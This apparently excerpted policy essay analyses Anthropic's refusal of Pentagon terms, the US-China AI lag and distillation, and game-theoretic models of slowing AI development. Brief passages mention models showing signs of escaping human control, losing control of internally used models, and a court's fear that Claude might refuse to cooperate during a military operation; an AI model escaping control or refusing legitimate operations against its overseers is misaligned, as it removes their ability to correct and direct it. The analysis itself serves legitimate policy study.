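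Google's refusal seems to have changed Google more than the military. According to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), it made the company wary of American defence work. But Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and by then Maven had spread throughout the US armed forces.

Palantir, which viewed military work much more favourably than Google did, benefited from the project. Its business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and a member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life". But Palantir might have won its role even if Google had stayed. It was already working on its part of Maven in 2018, and that part was the software that displays the results, not the algorithms Google supplied.

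### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 Google was one of the companies that replaced Anthropic at the US Defense Department, which also calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic's Claude had been the first frontier model on the US government's classified networks, and the Department used it within Palantir's Maven software. Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Department insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

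Amodei refused on February 26, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that current systems were too unreliable for such weapons and that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI. He also promised to help move the work to another supplier if the Department dropped Anthropic. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

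According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, OpenAI announced a contract for the same classified networks within hours. OpenAI had previously stayed out of this work because it didn't think its safeguards were ready. xAI had agreed to the Department's terms four days before the ban. On May 1 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

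The Pentagon signed a replacement for Anthropic in hours, but installing one took about seven months. In mid-March its chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin the move (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On September 10 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

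The BBC gave a different account in a story that MyJoyOnline reprinted as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. People familiar with the matter said that the military was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. The Department said on October 5 that it had stopped using Claude. Michael had a reason to make the change look easy, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, so it remains uncertain when Maven stopped using Claude.

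Anthropic helped prevent a gap in the military's supply of AI. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost for as long as the move took and the government allowed. Anthropic was not trying to deprive the military of AI, so the delay is a poor measure of the effect of a complete refusal.

It isn't clear whether the military ended up with worse AI. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). But Palantir sells customers the ability to switch between models, and neither man cited a test.

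### What the substitutes agreed to

The dispute was about limits, so the terms the replacement developers accepted matter more than the quality of their models. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of its contract, and Nolan describes Google's contract.

| Company | Surveillance and autonomous weapons | Control of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | Rules out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic keeps its safeguards for both |
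| OpenAI | Allows all lawful purposes, but not deliberate surveillance of Americans, nor independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI runs its own safety systems on cloud servers, with its staff involved |
| Google | Allows any lawful purpose, and says its AI "should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google must adjust its safety filters if the government asks |

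OpenAI said that its contract had stronger protections than Anthropic's earlier one because it could check how the Pentagon used its models. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claims about surveillance misleading at best. OpenAI added an explicit ban on deliberate surveillance on March 2, three days after announcing the deal, and Altman apologised for seeming "sloppy and opportunistic". The Intercept (2026) still objected that the public had no proof of the limits.

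Google's deal, signed about two months later, looks weaker than OpenAI's. Legal experts told Nolan that its wording on surveillance and weapons does not bind the Pentagon. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, considered it "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

Public attention may explain some of the difference. OpenAI changed its contract while customers were boycotting ChatGPT, whereas a Google researcher said some colleagues had not heard of the employees' letter against Google's deal. Anthropic's refusal helped create the scrutiny that OpenAI faced, so it may have improved the contract terms of the company that replaced it. The formula would leave out this effect if *h′* were a fixed number.

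Each new contract also made refusal look less useful to the next company. Google had refused in 2018, but when employees objected to its deal eight years later, the company could defend it by pointing out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms.

The Defense Department has since moved to depend less on any single developer. Replacing Anthropic took months because the military had built so much around Claude. Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake and that the priority was now to have several. If another company refuses the Department's terms, its competitors' models will already be in place.

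### The price and the example

Refusing cost Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, compare this with the company's annualized revenue, which was $14 billion in February 2026 and passed $47 billion in May. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store the day after the ban. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It still sold shares to the public in November, in one of the largest listings ever.

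In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two orders against Anthropic and found that the Department had violated the company's constitutional rights, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other. The appeals court thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, and did not require proof of hostile intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider.

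This punishment may deter other companies. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials told the appeals court in October that no company could keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Department disliked might lead to such an order. However, OpenAI published principles in July that rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI had claimed the same limits in February, so Anthropic's example may not have prompted the July principles.

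### Known quantities and guesses

The public record of dates, contract values and some of the wording shows that other companies replaced both Google and Anthropic. It does not establish that the replacements caused the same harm. The Department said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the purposes Anthropic ruled out, and no public evidence shows whether it has used another company's model for them. If it has not, *h* and *h′* are both close to zero for those uses so far. A Google researcher told Nolan that the greater danger was the precedent for more capable systems, which nobody can yet measure.

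Nobody has measured how much the two refusals changed other companies' behaviour. For Anthropic's founding, even the probability that another company would have filled its role if it had not been founded is a guess, as are Anthropic's effects on its rivals' speed and safety.

Two cases in which someone stepped in also do not show that *r* is always close to 1. In both, a rich government wanted an existing kind of product, and several companies were ready to sell it. If a developer declines to build a new and more dangerous kind of system, a replacement may take much longer to appear, especially if the developer's rivals rely on copying its work, as Chinese developers partly do with American models.

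## Would China overtake if American developers slowed down?

American developers and officials who argue against restraint usually have China in mind as the rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that the lead of American companies limits how far democracies can slow down, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if the slowdown exceeds the lead. He treats the lead as a number of months that a slowdown uses up. That is right only if Chinese developers would keep their present speed when American ones slowed down, but much of their speed seems to come from following American companies closely.

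### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures China's lag on a given day as the time since an American model first beat the score of that day's best Chinese model. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

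Later estimates range from a few weeks to ten months, partly because researchers use different tests. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Chinese companies may be unintentionally tuning their models to the public tests. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and found the best downloadable models 4.4 months behind the best closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months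 behind*.

Estimates of the gap also depend on their date, because progress comes in steps as companies release new models. In July 2026, models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba cut the gap to a few weeks, according to South China Morning Post reporting summarised in La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026). American companies then released stronger models. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag might grow to nine months.

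Some widely quoted figures measure the gap in scores rather than in time. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the performance gap as "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Converting a difference in scores into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising.

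Estimates based on release dates also leave out the models that American companies keep to themselves, often for months. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published a detailed analysis of the effects of an American slowdown in December 2026 that adds two months to the lag to account for these models. A reasonable working estimate of the lag is therefore six or seven months for released models and eight or nine for unreleased ones.

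Nearly all these figures show how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. scaling01 explains this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The case for or against slowing down depends on the second number, which depends on where the follower's progress comes from.

### Why the lead is not longer

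The top American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so the size of the American lead depends on the number of doublings in that advantage. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that an advantage of 16 times, or four doublings, gives a lead of about 13 months, a little over three months per doubling.

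Comparing whole countries gives a smaller ratio. According to Just Security, a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 found that the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, a ratio of roughly five to one.

Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind American ones. The Institute for Progress estimates that they would be about 13 months behind without distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this gain to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The evidence behind the estimate is scarce, so the exact number deserves little weight. But Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American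 AI*.

Distillation works well because it skips the part of training that uses the most computing power. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from its successes. A model that imitates another model's finished solutions avoids most of the failed attempts. In one study, training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

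Distillation is one kind of fast following, which means catching up cheaply by using a leader's published ideas, products, model outputs or leaked secrets. ChinaTalk compares it to riding behind another cyclist, where there is less wind. A company a few months behind can buy training data for much less than the leader paid and adopt methods the leader has already proved. It also learns what is worth building. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that, according to someone familiar with DeepSeek, the company would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

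A company cannot overtake the leader by copying alone. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power might compete. Training on the leader's outputs, known as distillation, could make its computing power go several times further, but probably not ten times. Even if it understood the leader's ideas at once, it would need perhaps three months to train a new model. Only inventing better methods could take it past the leader, and that is hard because testing new ideas also requires computing power. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because doing so might close the gap with Claude but was unlikely to take ByteDance past it.

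### Two ways of slowing down

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American slowdown. In one, the government limits what companies can put into research, for example by capping computing power or restricting the use of AI to automate the work. In the other, companies keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model.

The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough estimate of how much limits on research would set American developers back. The table assumes that Chinese computing power stays the same and that distillation always recovers half of the lead.

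| Cut in American research computing | Remaining advantage | Lead from computing alone | Lead after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| Nine-tenths | 1.6 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

The lead would shrink towards these levels gradually. Halving research would shorten it by less than two months, which supports ChinaTalk's conclusion that under such limits the United States would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it. A very deep cut would remove almost all of it. If distillation were worth a fixed 6.5 months instead of half the lead, cutting research by three-quarters would be enough to bring Chinese models level. Chinese developers would then have no better models to copy and could move ahead only through their own research.

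Delaying releases has a different effect. Suppose Chinese models trail released American models by seven months and unreleased ones by nine, and American companies begin holding every model back for an extra six months. If Chinese developers did not depend on American models at all, they would soon trail the released models by only one month but would still be nine months behind the unreleased ones. If they depended on American models completely, their progress would slip by six months, and the nine-month gap would grow to 15. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so delay should preserve the real American lead and might widen it, as ChinaTalk concludes.

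Delaying release, unlike pacing, lets capabilities grow just as fast inside the companies. It gives testers more time and keeps dangerous abilities from the public, but does little to stop a company from losing control of a model it is using internally, or spies from stealing one. It would also make Chinese companies appear to be catching up, since the public would see only the one-month gap. ChinaTalk expects either kind of slowdown to lose American companies some revenue, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

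### What could let China overtake

These calculations assume that distillation is important, which some people doubt. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that data from frontier models gives a developer a very good start on reasoning, but denies that distillation is the main driver of Chinese progress. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also argues that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese laboratories have published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. If Beren is right, Chinese developers would barely slow down when American ones did, and Amodei's idea of the lead as a stock of months would be roughly correct.

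Those who doubt that a shortage of chips would keep China behind have to explain why Chinese companies would invent more than rivals with far more chips. Some Chinese inventions are valuable, such as DeepSeek's method for reducing the memory a model needs. But Chinese companies usually publish such methods, so American companies can use them too, and the 16-fold gap in computing power remains.

American companies are trying to stop distillation of their models. Anthropic says its newest defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says testers trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. If these defences last, the American lead could grow towards 13 months, giving American companies more room to slow down. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American models, so an American slowdown would do less to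 slow China.

The defences may well not last. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese resellers provide access to Claude through foreign proxies, and that some also sell their users' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Coding is especially hard to protect because when a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can record every step and check the results without seeing the model's reasoning. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that companies and universities now routinely use American models' outputs and that Beijing encourages them to. Continued distillation would keep the American lead short, but Chinese progress would still depend on American progress.

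Chinese developers could also get more chips. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. In 2026, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the export limits. Smugglers supply others, and one network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. The largest source is chips rented in foreign data centres, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model there and fly home with it.

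Governments can close some of these routes. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began requiring export permits. In late 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) reportedly delayed some releases because it had less access to advanced chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that American officials had often taken months to act on warnings. It also notes that export controls constrain a whole industry more than any single training run. One impressive Chinese model is therefore poor evidence that the controls have failed.

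Huawei's chips are China's main hope for independence from foreign AI chips, and DeepSeek is adapting its software to them. But only about 16% of Huawei's 2026 AI chips use memory made in China, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production. An American slowdown of a year or two would probably end before Chinese chips could close the gap, but a ten-year slowdown might not.

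The Chinese government could also pool the country's chips in a single project. Both countries now divide their chips among many companies, as AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* points out, and a Chinese national project would be much larger than anything DeepSeek could build alone. But according to Hindustan Times, America's biggest technology companies each have more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined. Even a pooled Chinese effort would therefore start behind unless American companies cut their research very deeply.

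AI systems that do AI research might make a short lead decisive. If an American company doubled its speed by automating its research, and a Chinese company did the same six months later, the American company would gain an extra six months' worth of progress. It would also have more chips to run its automated researchers on, so the gap might keep widening. But if American companies agreed not to automate their research, and Chinese companies with similar models did, the same effect would help China. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automating AI research, but considers it less clear how much automation will speed up progress overall.

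### Slowing at home first

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could start to slow down before it reaches an agreement with China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that domestic limits would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Lifland and colleagues think the American government could impose these limits now with little preparation, then try to extend them to other countries.

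They offer four options, starting with the simplest:

- a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for serving customers and for published safety research, perhaps 70% and 25%;
- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months;
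- a limit on the total risk a company may create, as judged by independent assessors.

The second option's shares of 70% and 25% leave only 5% for unpublished research on capabilities. If companies now spend half their computing power on research, as in Gan's model, that would be a cut of nine-tenths, which reduces the lead to about a month in the table. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure capabilities and adjust the shares as it goes, so it could relax them if China came too close.

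Making American companies wait before using new models in their own research would reduce the American lead less than the other ways of slowing down. If Chinese models are about nine months behind what American laboratories have internally, a nine-month wait would leave researchers in both countries using AI of similar quality, and American companies would still have many more chips to run it on. A longer wait would give Chinese researchers better AI assistants than their American competitors could legally use.

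The case for going first therefore holds for moderate limits that last a year or two and that officials can loosen. It also depends on how large a lead Americans consider safe. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead was far enough and getting no clear answer from any of them. The policies they favoured implied that a larger lead is always better.

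Qian thinks this anxiety rests partly on Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity doesn't help AI without advanced chips. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's supposed data advantage matters less now that developers use more computing power for later stages of training than for learning from raw text. Unless officials say what lead would be enough, the argument for getting ahead first can justify postponing restraint forever. That argument also fails the test of sincerity from the arms trade, because nobody has said what evidence would change the policy.

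### What each government says and does

American officials talk about AI as a contest that one country will win. Trump said in late September 2026 that there would be "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place, according to IANS. The White House's AI plan is called "Winning the Race". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has written that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China in 2026 as "trailing substantially", in a clip played on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*. If Bessent is right, the United States has some room to slow down.

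Chinese statements present American caution as another form of competition. In July 2026 Beijing denounced American "hegemony" over AI, accused American companies of copying Chinese models and threatened trade retaliation, although its foreign ministry also said it was ready to work with Washington on AI. When Amodei proposed pacing in September, the Chinese response was to call it a "Cold War playbook", according to the newsletter writer Alberto. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua doubted in Global Times that any American company would actually slow down. The newspaper noted that Amodei had also asked in his essay for tighter controls on chips and distillation, so Chinese readers had some reason to be suspicious.

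In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could endanger humanity's survival. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but it weakens the claim that nobody in power in China takes the danger seriously. If Chinese leaders share this fear, they have less to gain from racing alone, and the contest looks more like an assurance game.

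What the two governments have done fits the language of an all-out race poorly:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Global dominance in AI | To be a world leader in AI by 2030 |
| Money | $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 | Less than a twentieth of that in disclosed private investment, plus state funding of unknown size |
| Chips | Approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China in January 2026, then announced tighter limits in November | Told its AI companies to hold off buying the H200, to protect its own chip industry |
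| Emphasis | The most capable models | Using AI widely, in factories and elsewhere |

If the American and Chinese governments believed that every month could decide the future, the United States would not sell China some of its best chips, and China would not turn them down. David Sacks, who argued that "every month counts" because the American lead was so short, also pushed in the White House to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. China's policy fits a longer competition over industry and self-sufficiency better than a sprint to superintelligence. Alexander goes further and says the Chinese "don't really believe in" superintelligence. The Qiushi essay casts doubt on that, and Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that the country may push harder for AGI.

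### How declaring a race can start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that people who say a race exists can help to create it. They warned that race rhetoric is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes countries feel insecure and makes cooperation harder. If a real race follows, developers have reasons to cut corners on safety, and the risk of conflict grows. If somebody wins the race, power could also become concentrated in the winner's hands.

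This can happen in an assurance game, where each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other. When Trump says that there will be no second place, Chinese officials have less reason to expect American restraint. If they respond by speeding up, American officials can cite that as proof that they were right. A race can start this way even if neither side wanted one. False beliefs about a rival can have the same effect as true ones, as American fears of a Soviet "missile gap" did in the late 1950s.

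In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, and that repeating the claim that it was could make it come true. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer by the same research group, traces how companies spread the idea. American fears grew after China published its 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

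This history shows that race rhetoric was useful to companies that wanted contracts or light regulation, but not how much it changed what governments did. The US Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but AI improved a lot in those years, so the department might have asked for more money anyway.

Part of the rivalry comes from governments rather than companies. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2025 that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, according to Just Security. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes Chinese work on using leading models to build military capabilities. Hegseth has ordered the American armed forces to integrate AI into various military systems. Even if politicians stopped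 talking about a race, each country's military would still want better AI than the other's.

Anthropic proposes widening the lead. In its scenarios for 2028, it argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation could give democracies a commanding lead, and that the real danger is a "neck-and-neck" contest in which neither side can risk slowing down. Armstrong's model partly supports this, since a leader that is further ahead can take more care. But the model treats each team's enmity as fixed, and controls designed to hold China back may well increase it. Chinese commentators already cite the controls as proof that American talk of safety is a cover for containment. The controls could therefore give American companies more room for caution while making Beijing less willing to join them in slowing down.

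## When holding back becomes the better choice

Whether Beijing or any other rival would join a slowdown depends on what it stands to gain from keeping an agreement and from breaking it. Laws, treaties and threats can change those gains. Suppose that A and B, which could be companies or countries, face these payoffs:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
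| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides race and get 2 points each when they could have had 4. But a side that breaks an agreement to hold back gains only 1 point (5 instead of 4), while each side loses 2 if the agreement collapses.

### Facing the same rival again

Suppose A and B make this choice every few months, and each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. Let *δ* be the weight a side gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is close to 1 for a patient side that expects the contest to go on. Holding back brings 4 in every round, while racing brings 5 once and 2 from then on. Adding up the rounds, holding back is at least as good if

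*δ* ≥ (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 1/3.

This condition seems easy to meet, since most companies care about the next few months at least a third as much as the present. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) therefore argues that modeling a race as a one-shot game makes it look harder to solve than it is.

The condition is harder to meet if cheating takes time to discover. If B needs three rounds to notice that A is racing, A collects 5 three times, and *δ* must be at least 0.69. The condition is also harder to meet if A's breach might leave B permanently unable to respond, so that A keeps getting 5. If the chance of this is *w*, the condition becomes *δ*(1 − *w*) ≥ 1/3, and when *w* is above two-thirds, even a perfectly patient side will race. Askell and colleagues note that very fast AI progress would make development more like a one-shot game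 for a similar reason.

Punishing a breach forever is also risky when the parties can misread each other. A delayed report or an ambiguous training run could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. Askell and colleagues suggest some forgiveness, such as returning to restraint after a period of retaliation, although a milder punishment deters less.

### Penalties and the trust they require

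A penalty can deter a breach even if the parties never deal with each other again. Deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If a party that races while the other side keeps the agreement faces an expected penalty of more than 1, racing is worth less than 4 to that party, and the dilemma becomes an assurance game.

A side that holds back alone still gets 0, so it needs some confidence in the other. Suppose the expected penalty is 2, which lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3, and nobody pays if both sides race because the agreement has collapsed. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is better for A when

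4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > 2/3.

Askell and colleagues use the general form of this inequality to identify five factors that make cooperation easier. One is trust, *p*, and the other four are the payoffs. In the game with a penalty of 2, changing any one payoff by one point in favor of cooperation lowers the trust required from two-thirds to one-half.

| Change | Askell and colleagues' term | How it might come about |
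|---|---|---|
| Holding back alone pays 1, not 0 | Low exposure | Insurance for whoever stops first |
| Racing alone pays 2, not 3 | Low advantage | Larger fines or trade penalties |
| Holding back together pays 5, not 4 | Shared upside | Shared benefits, such as joint safety research |
| Racing together pays 1, not 2 | Shared downside | Better evidence that a race is dangerous for everyone |

Insurance and evidence of a shared danger cannot by themselves make holding back the better choice, because neither makes holding back together worth more to a developer than racing while the others hold back. Warnings about catastrophe help most when they convince a developer that racing alone is dangerous too, as in Grace's example of a technology that could ruin both sides no matter who builds it.

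Proposed penalties look small by this measure. A draft American bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would fine the largest developers up to $1 million a day for breaking rules on safety plans, audits and incident reports (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Anthropic's revenue in May 2026 was running at about $129 million a day. A fine of less than 1% of revenue may persuade a company to file a report, but probably not to give up a lead.

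The prospect of losing a licence or facing an inspector can matter more than a fine. Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation in the American nuclear power and chemical industries. The nuclear industry's scheme has a better reputation, possibly because it works with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

### Paying rivals to hold back

Insurance for companies that stop first would address the worst outcome in the table, a payoff of 0. An AI company that pauses still has to pay for the computing power it has booked. A government could cover part of that bill, or guarantee some purchases, for a company that stopped after a model failed a safety test. If this raised the payoff for a company that holds back alone to 2, and the penalty stayed in place, the company would not need to trust its rivals. But a company with nothing ready to release might claim to be pausing for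 safety, so the insurer would need independent evidence of the reason for the pause.

Payments can also persuade a party that would rather race to hold back. Suppose A is ahead and expects 4.5 from a race, while B expects only 1, and each would still get 4 if both held back. Without a payment, A has no reason to agree. Holding back is worth 8 in total to the two of them and a race only 5.5, so B can give A 1 point. That leaves A with 5 and B with 3, both more than they expect from a race. Between countries, the payment might be a trade or security concession instead of money.

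### Pledges that depend on other people's pledges

Trust gets harder as the number of developers grows. If one developer racing is enough to spoil an agreement, each developer has to trust all the others. When a developer needs to be two-thirds sure that nobody else will race, and the others decide independently, it must be about 90% sure that each of the other four will hold back in a group of five. In a group of ten, it must be about 96% sure of each of the other nine.

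A developer that pledges to slow down only if its rivals do needs to trust them less, because the pledge does not commit it to holding back alone. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, asked every AI laboratory to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that none of them could be confident the others would follow. In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same, which avoids that problem.

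Companies that make conditional pledges may wait for each other and never start holding back, a weakness the pledges share with the companies' safety policies. A conditional pledge therefore needs a starting signal that everyone can see. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, whose scheme Felstead describes, propose using tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails one, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until researchers have dealt with the danger.

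In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. A leading developer that trusted this pledge would have less reason to rush as it neared AGI. But OpenAI did not say who would judge whether a rival met that description, and a company in second place has good reasons to deny that the leader does.

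A treaty can do the same by taking effect only when enough states have joined. In the example, suppose a treaty binds A and B only if both ratify it. A side that ratifies gets 4 if the other does too and 2 if it doesn't, while a side that refuses gets 2 either way. Ratifying can't leave a side worse off, provided that both keep the treaty. Once the treaty is in force, however, a side can again get 5 by racing alone, so a minimum participation rule helps states join an agreement but does not make them keep it.

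The economist Scott Barrett, who studies environmental treaties, has shown why this is harder with many countries. Suppose there are ten, and each one that holds back loses 5 but gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all ten hold back, each has a net gain of 5. A treaty among six gives each member a net gain of 1, and no member wants to leave, because the remaining five would then gain nothing and give up. A seventh country would get 2 by joining but gets 6 by staying out, so the treaty stops growing at six.

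Requiring all ten countries to join may not solve the problem. If the other nine would really give up without it, each country would have to choose between 5 and 0. But the nine would still gain 4 each by going ahead, so their threat may be a bluff, and the tenth might refuse to join so as to gain 9. Barrett favours trade restrictions against countries that stay out. In this example, they would work if they reduced the tenth country's gain by more than 4. Such restrictions hurt outsiders more as more countries join, and Barrett gives them much of the credit for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

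For AI, advanced chips would be the obvious thing to restrict, because a few countries control their supply. The United States already limits China's access to them, but with the aim of staying ahead. Such controls give a country a reason to accept the same limits as everyone else only if doing so would end the controls.

In Barrett's example, six countries that cut pollution do some good even if others don't join, whereas a single developer outside an AI agreement might overtake everyone in it. But few countries and companies can build frontier models at present, so an agreement could cover nearly all of them with few signatures.

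### Whether competing companies may agree to slow down

Governments often want companies to stay trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which hurts the companies but helps their customers. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end such wars, and a pact to slow AI development looks much like one of those agreements.

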